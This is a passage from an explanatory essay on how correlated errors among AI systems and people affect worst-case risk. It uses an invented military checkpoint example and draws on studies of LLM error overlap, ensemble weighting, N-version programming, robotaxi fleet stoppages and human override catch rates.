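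Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of 0.01%, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1%, so −log p falls by a quarter. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold step, the worst query in 10,000 would have a probability of about 0.6% and the worst in 100,000 about 2%. A developer could make this forecast without having seen any harmful answers.

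Small probabilities can also add up when no query is especially dangerous. The chance of at least one bad answer to n queries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance, this comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, generating up to 100,000 queries for each. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets up to 1,000 times larger. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across their main tests of the worst query, 72% were that close. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, because some forecasts were far off.

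About 34% of the straight-line method's forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The straight-line method may be good enough to warn a developer that trouble is likely, but it would be a poor basis for promising that a disaster will happen less than once in a million uses.

All these forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts from 30% of a set of harmful queries to the other 70%. However, this test strongly favoured the assumption, because the set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each and was split at random, so both parts probably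 contained versions of nearly every query.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried a harder case, using real user prompts marked as toxic to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum say the method works only if the line stays straight far beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of input that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 100 million causes a failure, a test of a million prompts will probably miss it, while ten billion prompts in use will cause about a hundred failures.

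Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this typically cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about three. The approach seems promising for failures that develop gradually, but the checkpoint fault might give no warning. If it appears only when the enemy repaints its vehicles, the near misses in an ordinary month have other causes, and a line through them would not help forecast the fault.

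### Rare human disasters are uncertain too

Not knowing how bad the AI's worst month could be is not in itself a reason to prefer the guards. Their year without a mass mistake also provides only twelve monthly trials of anything that could mislead them all at once, such as an unclear order. If such an order made half their decisions wrong for a month, they could average as many as 13,400 errors a month under the same 22% ceiling.

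Even the human driving benchmark is uncertain. Kalra and Paddock note that one year's deaths only estimate the underlying rate, that many injuries and crashes go unreported, and that the rate changes over time. The death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), it has since stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4. This figure is still precise compared with what is known about errors in war, because Americans drive around three trillion miles a year and the authorities count both the miles and the deaths. A comparable rate for soldiers would require a count of all the decisions that did not end in disaster, and armies have little reason to keep one.

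People may still have the longer record. If guards had run the checkpoints for 25 years without a month of mass error, the ceiling on their rate of such months would be about 1%, compared with 22% for an AI with one clean year. That would be a good reason to trust the guards more, provided that they, their orders and the enemy had not changed much over that time.

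## Testing whether machine errors happen together

In the checkpoint AI's worst month, half its decisions went wrong together. Scharre worried about this kind of failure in his 2016 paper on autonomous weapons. He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before a person corrects it, which depends on the weapon's power, speed, ammunition and reach, and on how long people take to respond. Since copies share their flaws, he argues, an army should add up the damage potential of all weapons of the same type in use at one time. If one faulty drone could hit six wrong targets before running out of missiles, a fleet of 500 with the same fault could hit 3,000.

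Scharre describes a real example of a replicated flaw from the F-22 fighter's first deployment to the Pacific. When eight of the jets crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down, and the aircraft were nearly lost. Testing had not revealed how the software would react to the date line.

He says people tend to be idiosyncratic. One person's mistake can cause many casualties, but he thinks thousands of people across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is plausible, though he offers no measurements to support it.

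### What correlation does to the worst month

The correlation between two decisions, ρ, is 0 if an error in one makes an error in the other no more likely, and 1 if they always go wrong together. If each of n decisions has probability p of being wrong, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the total number of errors is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the square bracket is the variance when errors are independent, and the standard deviation is the square root of the whole expression. Because the formula multiplies ρ by n − 1, a very small correlation can have a large effect. With 100,000 decisions, a ρ of 0.001 makes the standard deviation about ten times as large as it would be with independent errors.

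The checkpoint AI gets 1.49% of its decisions wrong in the long run. If its errors were independent, the standard deviation of its monthly total would be √(100,000 × 0.0149 × 0.9851), or about 38. But its error rate is 1% in an ordinary month and about 50% in a month with the fault. The correlation between two decisions in the same month is the variance of that monthly rate divided by p(1 − p):

ρ = (0.01 × 0.99 × 0.49²) / (0.0149 × 0.9851) ≈ 0.16

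The 0.49 is the gap between the two rates. This correlation raises the standard deviation to about 4,900 errors but leaves the average at 1,490. Dividing n by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent decisions whose error rate would vary as much, which is about six for this AI.

The standard deviation still doesn't fully determine how bad the worst month is. An AI that made about 22,700 errors in five months out of a hundred, and about 370 in each of the rest, would have the same average and the same correlation. Its worst months would be less than half as bad but five times as frequent.

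A trial can also miss the correlation entirely. The AI's errors at different checkpoints are independent in ordinary months, so an army that tested it for twelve such months would calculate a ρ of about zero.

### Measuring shared errors

When answers come from a list of options, researchers can take the cases that two decision-makers both got wrong and count how often they chose the same wrong answer. With four options, two decision-makers picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. This measure is useless at the checkpoint. The only options there are "threat" and "no threat", so two decision-makers who are both wrong about a vehicle must have given the same answer.

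Error consistency works for such decisions. It compares how often two decision-makers are both right or both wrong with how often their accuracies alone would produce that result:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two guards each misjudge 10 of the same 100 vehicles. If their errors were independent, they would share about one error, and their expected agreement would be 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. If they share five errors, they are both right on 85 vehicles and both wrong on 5, so their observed agreement is 90% and κ is 0.44. When two decision-makers are equally accurate, as here, κ equals the ρ in the variance formula.

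For graded judgements, such as scores out of ten, researchers compare residuals, which are the decision-maker's scores minus reference scores. A high correlation between two decision-makers' residuals means that they tend to overrate and underrate the same cases.

### Language models that err alike

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied the first measure to two public leaderboards. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, and the figures were 60% and 33%.

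They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and rated a quarter of the pairings themselves as a reference. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation of residuals was about 0.65. That figure depends partly on the reference, because any quirk in the human ratings would push all the models' residuals in the same direction.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but on HELM this added only about two percentage points to their agreement. Accuracy made more difference. The study's regression predicts that two average models from different companies would agree on 60% of the HELM questions they both missed, while two models each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on about 74%. If that pattern holds, the more accurate models an army would prefer to use would also be less useful as checks on each other.

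Models sold under different company names may be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer both missed about 22% of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

They then simulated 20 employers, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the employers had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so the 20% figure does not measure unfair rejections.

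In a second simulation, each employer hired one person. The result favoured the machines, because employers hired the best people when they used the most recent models, even though those models were more alike than models chosen at random. Greater accuracy mattered more than diversity in this simulation, but it included no rare disaster that diversity might have prevented.

### Shared faults or hard questions

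The main challenge to that study is a paper that shares one of its authors, Nikhil Garg. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models get 1% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, with independent errors within each group. If a tenth of the questions are hard, each model is wrong 5.9% of the time. If their errors were independent across all questions, both would be wrong on 0.35% of them. In this example, both are wrong on 2.5%, about seven times as many.

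To allow for this, Jo and colleagues used a method from educational testing. The probability that model j gets item i right rises with

aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, and aᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. They treated each answer option as an item, so the method also allows for tempting wrong answers. When they reanalysed the two leaderboards this way, the excess correlation shrank substantially. For some pairs it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

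They also found that this method can hide a real similarity between models. They trained 40 random forests, models that combine many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. When they analysed the forests alone, the errors seemed uncorrelated, because the method treated any case that all the forests got wrong as a hard case. The similarity appeared only after they added other kinds of model for comparison. OpenAI's models on HELM showed the same pattern.

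Jo and colleagues can't tell whether the HELM models share faults or merely fail on the same hard questions. The evidence for shared faults is stronger for the Hugging Face models, which fell into two clusters that matched who built them more closely than which subjects they were good at.

An army could make the same mistake by testing only versions of its own checkpoint AI. If every version misjudged a vehicle, that vehicle would seem hard for anyone to judge, but the army would need to test people or very different systems on it to find out.

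For the worst month, though, it may not matter whether errors coincide because the models are linked or because the cases are hard. Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of shared errors without assuming a link between the models. An analyst could say that the month with the checkpoint fault had unusually hard cases, and the AI would still make 50,000 errors. The explanation matters more when choosing a remedy, because a second system helps only if the same cases are not also hard for it.

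### Gaps in shared data

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows mathematically how models trained on the same data can share a fault. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 is of an unusual but harmless type. A training set of 1,000 random vehicles has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of that type. Every model trained on that set might then treat such vehicles as threats and still score well overall.

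Retraining the models with different random settings can remove errors caused by chance in training, but it can't supply examples missing from the data. In the worst case, according to Cohen and colleagues, making joint failure rarer takes more independent data, and each cut in its probability by the same factor requires the same additional amount. In the example, the chance of missing the type falls to about 5% with 3,000 vehicles and about 0.25% with 6,000.

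### A weak comparison with human forecasters

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares correlated errors in machines and people more directly. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

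This comparison seems unreliable. Both forecasters' errors are measured against the same outcome, so the errors are correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Two forecasters who picked random numbers between 0 and 1 for events that happened half the time would have an error correlation of 0.75. The human range also comes from earlier research, and Spiro reports no equivalent figure for individual people on the same questions.

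There is better evidence that the models are biased in the same direction. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### When a whole fleet stops

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how correlated errors can arise. It affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker that it can go, and waits for the answer.

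Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But too many of them asked for help at once. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) says the backlog of requests began at about 5 pm. Some cars stood at intersections waiting for a reply, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

According to the filing, 829 cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and there were 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The number of stops differs from the number of stranded cars because one car could stop several times and some stops had other causes, such as congestion. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself.

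The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The agency says that its records are incomplete and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

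Waiting for confirmation was a cautious choice for any single car, but it failed because hundreds of cars followed the same rule in the same conditions and relied on the same remote staff. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, robotaxis were also blocking one another, and remote helpers who treat each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam.

Little of this would show up in Waymo's impressive injury record, because a delayed ambulance is not a crash. However, the company could respond by updating the software of every car. When identical systems share a fault, the same repair can work for all of them, whereas an army that finds a bad habit among its guards has to retrain each one.

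A failure in the Chinese city of Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was closer to the checkpoint fault. Driverless taxis run by Baidu stopped in live traffic, some of them on elevated roads. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu says that 100 or more taxis stopped and that police reported no injuries. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100 and says that several following vehicles ran into stopped taxis. It attributes the failure to lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered the same stop-in-place rule in each car. That explanation is provisional, because FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Baidu had not published the cause.

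Regulators can also halt a fleet because of what happens to a few cars. In November 2026, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). A ban on the whole fleet makes sense if every car is likely to handle a construction zone the same way.

In San Francisco and Wuhan, the cars failed by stopping, which probably limited the harm. Weapons with a shared fault that made them fire could do far more damage in the same few hours.

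### How different people really are

There is good evidence that people's errors are not independent either. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which people identified objects in distorted photographs. People tended to fail on the same images, and their errors matched each other's more closely than they matched any model's. This overlap largely disappeared only when the distortion was so severe that everyone was guessing. Because the comparison was between people and models, it does not show whether two people's errors are more alike than two models' errors.

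Some evidence supports Scharre. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett's finding that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did. However, similar answers to a creative task are not necessarily errors.

Some of the errors that models share may also have come from people. Spiro found that, across five subject areas, Metaculus forecasters' biases before the launch of ChatGPT closely resembled the models' biases (a correlation of 0.87). With only five data points, the resemblance could be chance, but it would be expected if the models had learned these biases from human writing.

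Soldiers have more in common than strangers looking at photographs, because they train from the same manuals, follow the same orders and often rely on the same intelligence. Ramos's platoon fired on the wrong location even though its reports seemed to agree. Reports from people in the same situation, with the same expectations, are weaker confirmation than the same number of independent reports.

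The variance formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose a confusing order doubles the guards' error rate from 3% to 6% in one month out of ten.

| | Correlation between decisions | Standard deviation of monthly errors | Errors in a bad month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards who err independently | 0 | 54 | about 3,150 |
| Guards with the confusing order | 0.0025 | about 900 | about 6,000 |
| AI with the shared fault | 0.16 | about 4,900 | about 50,000 |

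A correlation too small to notice in most studies makes the guards' monthly total about 16 times as variable. Their bad month is still far milder than the AI's. Their total would be as variable as the AI's if, in one month out of a hundred, an order caused them to get about half their decisions wrong.

Scharre's claim therefore requires only that a common cause rarely misleads so many people at once, not that people err independently. That seems likely when guards use their own judgement and less likely when they follow a strict rule. If an army ordered its guards to treat every white van as a threat, obedient guards would make the same mistake at all 1,000 checkpoints. An army could measure the difference by showing the same recorded vehicles to several units, giving some of them a misleading order, and counting how many guards in each group made the same errors.

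## Calculating what a less accurate human can add

A guard who makes three times as many mistakes as the AI can still improve its decisions if enough of the guard's mistakes involve different vehicles from the AI's. Error diversity is the degree to which decision-makers err on different cases. An ensemble combines their judgements into one decision.

### Why disagreement helps

Suppose a convoy contains 10 vehicles. An AI studying a drone image estimates 12, and a human analyst estimates 6. The analyst's error is twice the AI's, but the average of the two estimates is 9, which is closer to the truth than either.

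Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact formula for this effect:

ensemble error = average error − disagreement

The AI's squared error is 4 and the analyst's is 16, so the average squared error is 10. Disagreement is the average squared distance between each estimate and the ensemble's answer. Both estimates are 3 away from the ensemble's answer of 9, so the disagreement is 3² = 9. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 10 − 9 = 1.

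The proof starts by writing each member's error as the ensemble's error plus the difference between that member's answer and the ensemble's. When we square these errors and average them, the cross terms vanish because the positive and negative differences cancel out. The result holds for any positive weights that sum to one.

Disagreement can't be negative, so the ensemble's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors, but it can be larger than the best member's. If the analyst had estimated 14, an error of the same size in the other direction, the combined estimate would have been 13, with a squared error of 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 4 for the AI alone. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a million identical networks contain no more information than one, and that a member's best weight can be zero if that member is too inaccurate or too similar to the rest.

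### How much weight to give the human

Over many cases, the best weight depends on how widely each judge's errors vary and how closely they are correlated. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the AI's errors, σ₂ that of the human's and ρ the correlation between them, and assume that neither judge is too high or too low on average. If the human's estimate has weight w and the AI's has weight 1 − w, the average squared error is

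(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

With no weight on the human, this is σ₁². As w starts to rise from zero, the error changes at a rate of 2σ₁(ρσ₂ − σ₁). The human therefore helps only if that rate is negative, which means

ρ < σ₁/σ₂

If the human's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's, the correlation has to be below 0.5. The weight that minimises the error is

w = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

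Lista (2016), in *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method*, gives this formula for combining measurements from physics experiments. With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 2, it produces these results:

| Correlation of errors | Best weight for the human | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 9% |
| 0.41 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.5 or more | 0 | none |

The last row assumes weights can't be negative. Without that limit, the formula would give the human a weight of about −8% at a correlation of 0.6, which moves the combined answer away from the human's estimate. This can work in theory, because a human who shares the AI's errors and exaggerates them reveals which way the AI has probably erred. But it would reduce the squared error by only 1.5%, and Lista warns that results with negative weights depend heavily on knowing the correlation accurately.

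Giving the human too much weight is also harmful. At a correlation of 0.2, any weight above 29% makes the combination worse than the AI alone, and a simple average raises the squared error by 45%. Equal weights are a poor choice when one judge is known to be much less accurate, even though forecasters often find them hard to beat, a result that *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) calls the "forecast combination puzzle".

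A small fixed weight on the human's answer also does little to correct a rare, severe error by the AI. If a fault made the AI's count wrong by 50 vehicles and the analyst's count was right, giving the analyst's count a 14% weight would still leave the combined count wrong by 43. To stop such an error, the human needs a way to block the AI's answer.

### When both must agree to act

At a checkpoint, the army could require the AI and a guard to agree before anyone shoots. Suppose that, judging separately, the AI would wrongly shoot at 1% of harmless vehicles and the guard at 3%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.03%, of harmless vehicles. With correlated errors, the probability is

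p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

At a correlation of 0.41, which Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured between people and AI models on much harder questions, it is

0.0003 + 0.41 × 0.0170 ≈ 0.0073, or 0.73%

The guard would then block about 27% of the AI's wrongful shootings, compared with 97% if their errors were independent.

The same rule also lets either judge block a shot at a real attacker. Suppose that the AI recognises 95% of attackers, the guard recognises 90%, and 1,000 of the month's 100,000 vehicles are attackers. These figures are invented. The table uses the same correlation for both kinds of error.

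| | Harmless vehicles shot at | Attackers let through |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 990 | 50 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 30 | 145 |
| Both must agree, correlation of 0.41 | 719 | 118 |

The additional attackers let through are among the extra ordinary errors that come from involving a less accurate human. If errors are independent, the rule prevents about ten wrongful shootings for each extra attacker it lets through. If they are correlated, it prevents only four, so an army that considered a missed attacker five times as bad as a wrongful shooting would do better with the AI alone.

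The guard's contribution is modest in an ordinary month, which the calculation above covers, but very large in a month when the AI fails badly. If a fault made the AI decide to shoot at half the harmless vehicles, there would be 49,500 wrongful shootings without the guard. With the guard, there would be at most 2,970, because the two can't both be wrong about more vehicles than the guard alone is. This limit holds at any correlation, provided that the guard judges each vehicle without seeing the AI's answer and still errs on only 3% of harmless vehicles.

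But the rule gives no protection against a fault that makes the AI miss attackers, because a guard who spotted them all still couldn't act without the AI's agreement. Designers of nuclear protection systems worry more about inaction, and *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a two-channel system in which either channel can shut the plant down. At the checkpoint, letting either judge order a shot would reduce missed attackers to about 3% at the same correlation, but raise wrongful shootings to about 3.3% of harmless vehicles.

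### Why separate work does not make errors independent

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence more directly than most. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested it on N-version programming, the method Butler and Finelli examined, in which separately written programs vote. Each program was written for a simplified anti-missile system and had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor.

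Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions without discussing the task with one another. Each version first had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program that had already undergone several million tests.

Each version was very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% of the tests right. But two or more versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent, and on two of those tests eight versions failed.

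Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically valid but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different orders. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame. The shared failures they first examined all involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer's program also shared several faults with others.

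The programs were short, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, so the tenfold figure may not apply elsewhere. Extra versions still helped on average. According to Littlewood and colleagues, majority systems made from three of these versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, although some were considerably less reliable than some of the single versions.

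The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are trying the idea again because language models have made programs easy to write. But if the same model writes every version, the versions might share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

Littlewood and colleagues explain the students' result with a model by Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of case x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For any particular case, two separately written programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all cases, the probability that both fail is

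(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is what we would expect if failures were independent. The second is the effect of hard cases that Jo and colleagues described for language models. It is zero only if every case is equally hard. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, a program fails on 0.58% of cases and two programs fail together on 0.37%. If their failures were independent, they would fail together on about 0.003%.

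A second model, by Littlewood and Miller, allows different methods to find different cases difficult. If methods A and B have their own difficulty functions, the probability that both fail is

(A's average difficulty × B's average difficulty) + covariance of the two difficulties

The covariance is negative if the cases that are hard for A tend to be easy for B. Suppose half the harmless vehicles arrive at night and half carry unusual loads by day. The AI wrongly flags 0.1% of the night vehicles and 1.9% of those with unusual loads, while the guard wrongly flags 5.5% and 0.5%. Their overall rates are still 1% and 3%, but they are both wrong only 0.0075% of the time, a quarter of the rate under independence. If the guard's two rates were swapped, so that the guard also did worse on unusual loads, both would be wrong 0.0525% of the time.

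An army might therefore gain more by training guards on vehicles that the AI misjudges than by raising the guards' overall accuracy, but it would first need to know which vehicles those are. Littlewood and colleagues stress that engineers have to measure dependence and can't assume independence. They also doubt that anyone could justify relying on a negative covariance in a real system.

### A person who sees the machine's answer

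In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied this reasoning to breast screening, in which software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. If the reader and the software search the image separately, the probability that both miss a cancer again includes a covariance term. Strigini and colleagues argue that an aid that was especially good at finding the cancers readers miss could be very useful, even if it was much worse than readers at finding most others.

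In practice, the reader may look at the image and the software's marks together. The reader's errors then depend on the software's answer as well as on the case, and the probability of missing a cancer becomes

P(software finds it) × P(reader misses it when the software finds it) + P(software misses it) × P(reader misses it when the software misses it)

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with made-up figures of a realistic size:

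| Cancers | Software misses | Reader misses when software finds it | Reader misses when software misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 41% | 40% | 90% |

If 90% of cancers are easy, readers using the software miss 18.9% of all cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers this only to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. With perfect software, readers would still miss 16.6%. These predictions assume that readers don't change their behaviour, but Strigini and colleagues warn that readers might become less attentive as the software improves.

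At the checkpoint, the 2,970 limit could therefore be too low if guards saw the AI's answer first. A guard who wrongly flags 3% of harmless vehicles when judging alone might flag far more after the AI has labeled them threats.

### A guard or a second AI

An army could also use a different AI as the second judge, which may be better on average. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini, had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a committee of three people. If someone always picked the right answer when either judge had it, pairing a model with people would give an accuracy of 78.1% to 79.1%, compared with 74.9% for the two models. The people therefore had more to add than a second model, but they were almost as accurate as the models on these tasks. The methods Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between the answers also improved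 accuracy only a little on average.

A human whose errors are less correlated with an AI's may still add less than a second AI if the human is much less accurate. Under the two-judge formula, adding a second AI as accurate as the first would cut squared error by 20% if the two AIs' errors had a correlation of 0.60. Adding a human whose errors are twice as large would cut it by only 1%, even if the correlation with the first AI's errors were 0.41. To match the second AI's reduction at that lower correlation, the human's errors could be at most about 15% larger than the first AI's.

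The shared fault changes the comparison. Suppose the army again requires two judges to agree before shooting, and the second AI wrongly flags 1% of harmless vehicles. The figures below for ordinary months use the correlations from Shi and colleagues. For the month with the fault, the ranges cover every case from independent errors to completely overlapping ones.

| Second judge | Wrongful shootings in an ordinary month | Wrongful shootings in the month with the fault |
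|---|---|---|
| None | 990 | 49,500 |
| Guard | 719 | 1,485 to 2,970 |
| Second AI without the fault | 598 | 495 to 990 |
| Second AI with the same fault | 598 | 49,500 |

If the fault occurs in one month out of a hundred, the guard leads to fewer wrongful shootings than the second AI over the long run only if the chance that the second AI shares the fault is above roughly 30%. An army that cared only about the month with the fault should prefer the guard if that chance is above about 5%. Two armies that both put the chance at 15% could therefore reasonably choose different judges.

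A clean record in ordinary months or a different company name would reveal little about that chance. A second AI that used different sensors and independently collected training data would be a stronger candidate. The figures also overstate the guard's performance if the cause of the fault, such as new enemy camouflage, confuses people too.

### When a majority vote works

With three or more judges, an army could follow the majority. The usual argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) state it in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*: if jurors vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more accurate than any one of them. For example, if three independent judges are each right 90% of the time, their majority is right 97.2% of the time.

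The theorem doesn't cover judges of unequal accuracy. Adding less accurate judges can lower or raise the error rate. Suppose an AI errs on 1% of cases and votes with two guards who err independently on 3%. The majority is wrong about 0.15% of the time. If the guards err on 10%, the majority is wrong 1.2% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone, because the guards too often outvote the AI when it is right. In this example, the guards help as long as each errs on less than about 9% of cases.

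Voting also fails when most judges are wrong about a particular kind of case. If a disguised vehicle gives each judge a 40% chance of being right, a majority of three has a 35% chance, and adding more judges would lower it further. Copies of one system also don't provide independent votes. If two copies of an AI always agreed, a panel of those copies and one guard would always reach the AI's answer.

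More varied judges don't guarantee a better majority decision either. Littlewood and colleagues report constructed examples in which a majority-vote system built with three different methods is less reliable than one built with a single method, even though the methods are equally reliable on their own.

### Combining judges without knowing how they err together

Another option is to follow whichever judge is more confident. Peng and colleagues show that this can fail even when both judges are calibrated, meaning that when they are 90% sure, they are right 90% of the time. Suppose a guard is 90% sure that each of 100 vehicles is a threat, and 10 turn out to be harmless. The AI might be only 60% sure that those 10 are harmless. Someone following the more confident judge would side with the guard and be wrong about all 10.

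Their theorem is much more general and covers any fixed rule that turns the judges' probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same judge, it is less accurate than the least accurate judge in some situations. For example, with the detection rates used earlier, the rule that both must agree would make more errors than either the AI or the guard alone if nine out of ten vehicles were attackers.

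The one exception is that a judge can safely overrule the other when certain of the answer. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one judge could make the decisions while the other corrects only obvious mistakes. This is a sensible role for a guard, but the guarantee holds only if the guard is never certain and wrong, which is hard to achieve under fire. The theorem also concerns guarantees of average accuracy. It doesn't show that combining judges usually fails, and a rule that loses some average accuracy may still prevent the worst month.

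*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) considers a person who knows their own accuracy but not the AI's. The mathematics also works with the roles reversed, for an army that has tested its AI thoroughly but doesn't know how well its guards judge in war. If the army knew exactly how the guards' and the AI's judgements related to the truth, any new information from the guards could improve its estimates. Without that knowledge, it can still be sure of an improvement if the guards' judgements have at least a minimum relationship with the truth and their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the AI's.

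If the errors might be positively correlated, an improvement is guaranteed only when

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the AI's estimates that is error)

where γ is the largest possible covariance between the two judges' errors and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the guards' judgements and the truth. If δ is 1 and error makes up 20% of the variance in the AI's estimates, γ has to be below 0.2. If a better AI reduces that share to 2%, γ has to be below 0.02. As the AI improves, even a slight overlap in errors can remove the guarantee.

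Byun and Wilder found that people's errors and language models' errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social science tasks. Asking the models to consider what others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it. An army could measure how often its checkpoint guards and the AI make the same mistakes by having them separately judge recordings of the same vehicles, but it would learn little about the month with the fault from recordings of ordinary months.

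## Measuring whether people catch the machine's errors

A guard who can override the AI may replace a wrong decision with a right one, or a right decision with a wrong one. The catch rate is the share of the machine's errors on which the person is right. The false-correction rate is the share of the machine's right answers on which the person is wrong, and would do damage by overriding. Overall human accuracy mixes the two:

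human accuracy = machine's error rate × catch rate + machine's accuracy × (1 − false-correction rate)

In an ordinary month, the checkpoint AI gets 1,000 of its 100,000 decisions wrong. Suppose two groups of guards judge the same vehicles, and each group makes 3,000 errors.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors on which the guards are right | 900 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
| AI's right decisions on which the guards are wrong | 2,900 of 99,000 | 2,100 of 99,000 |
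| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| False-correction rate | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Overall accuracy | 97% | 97% |

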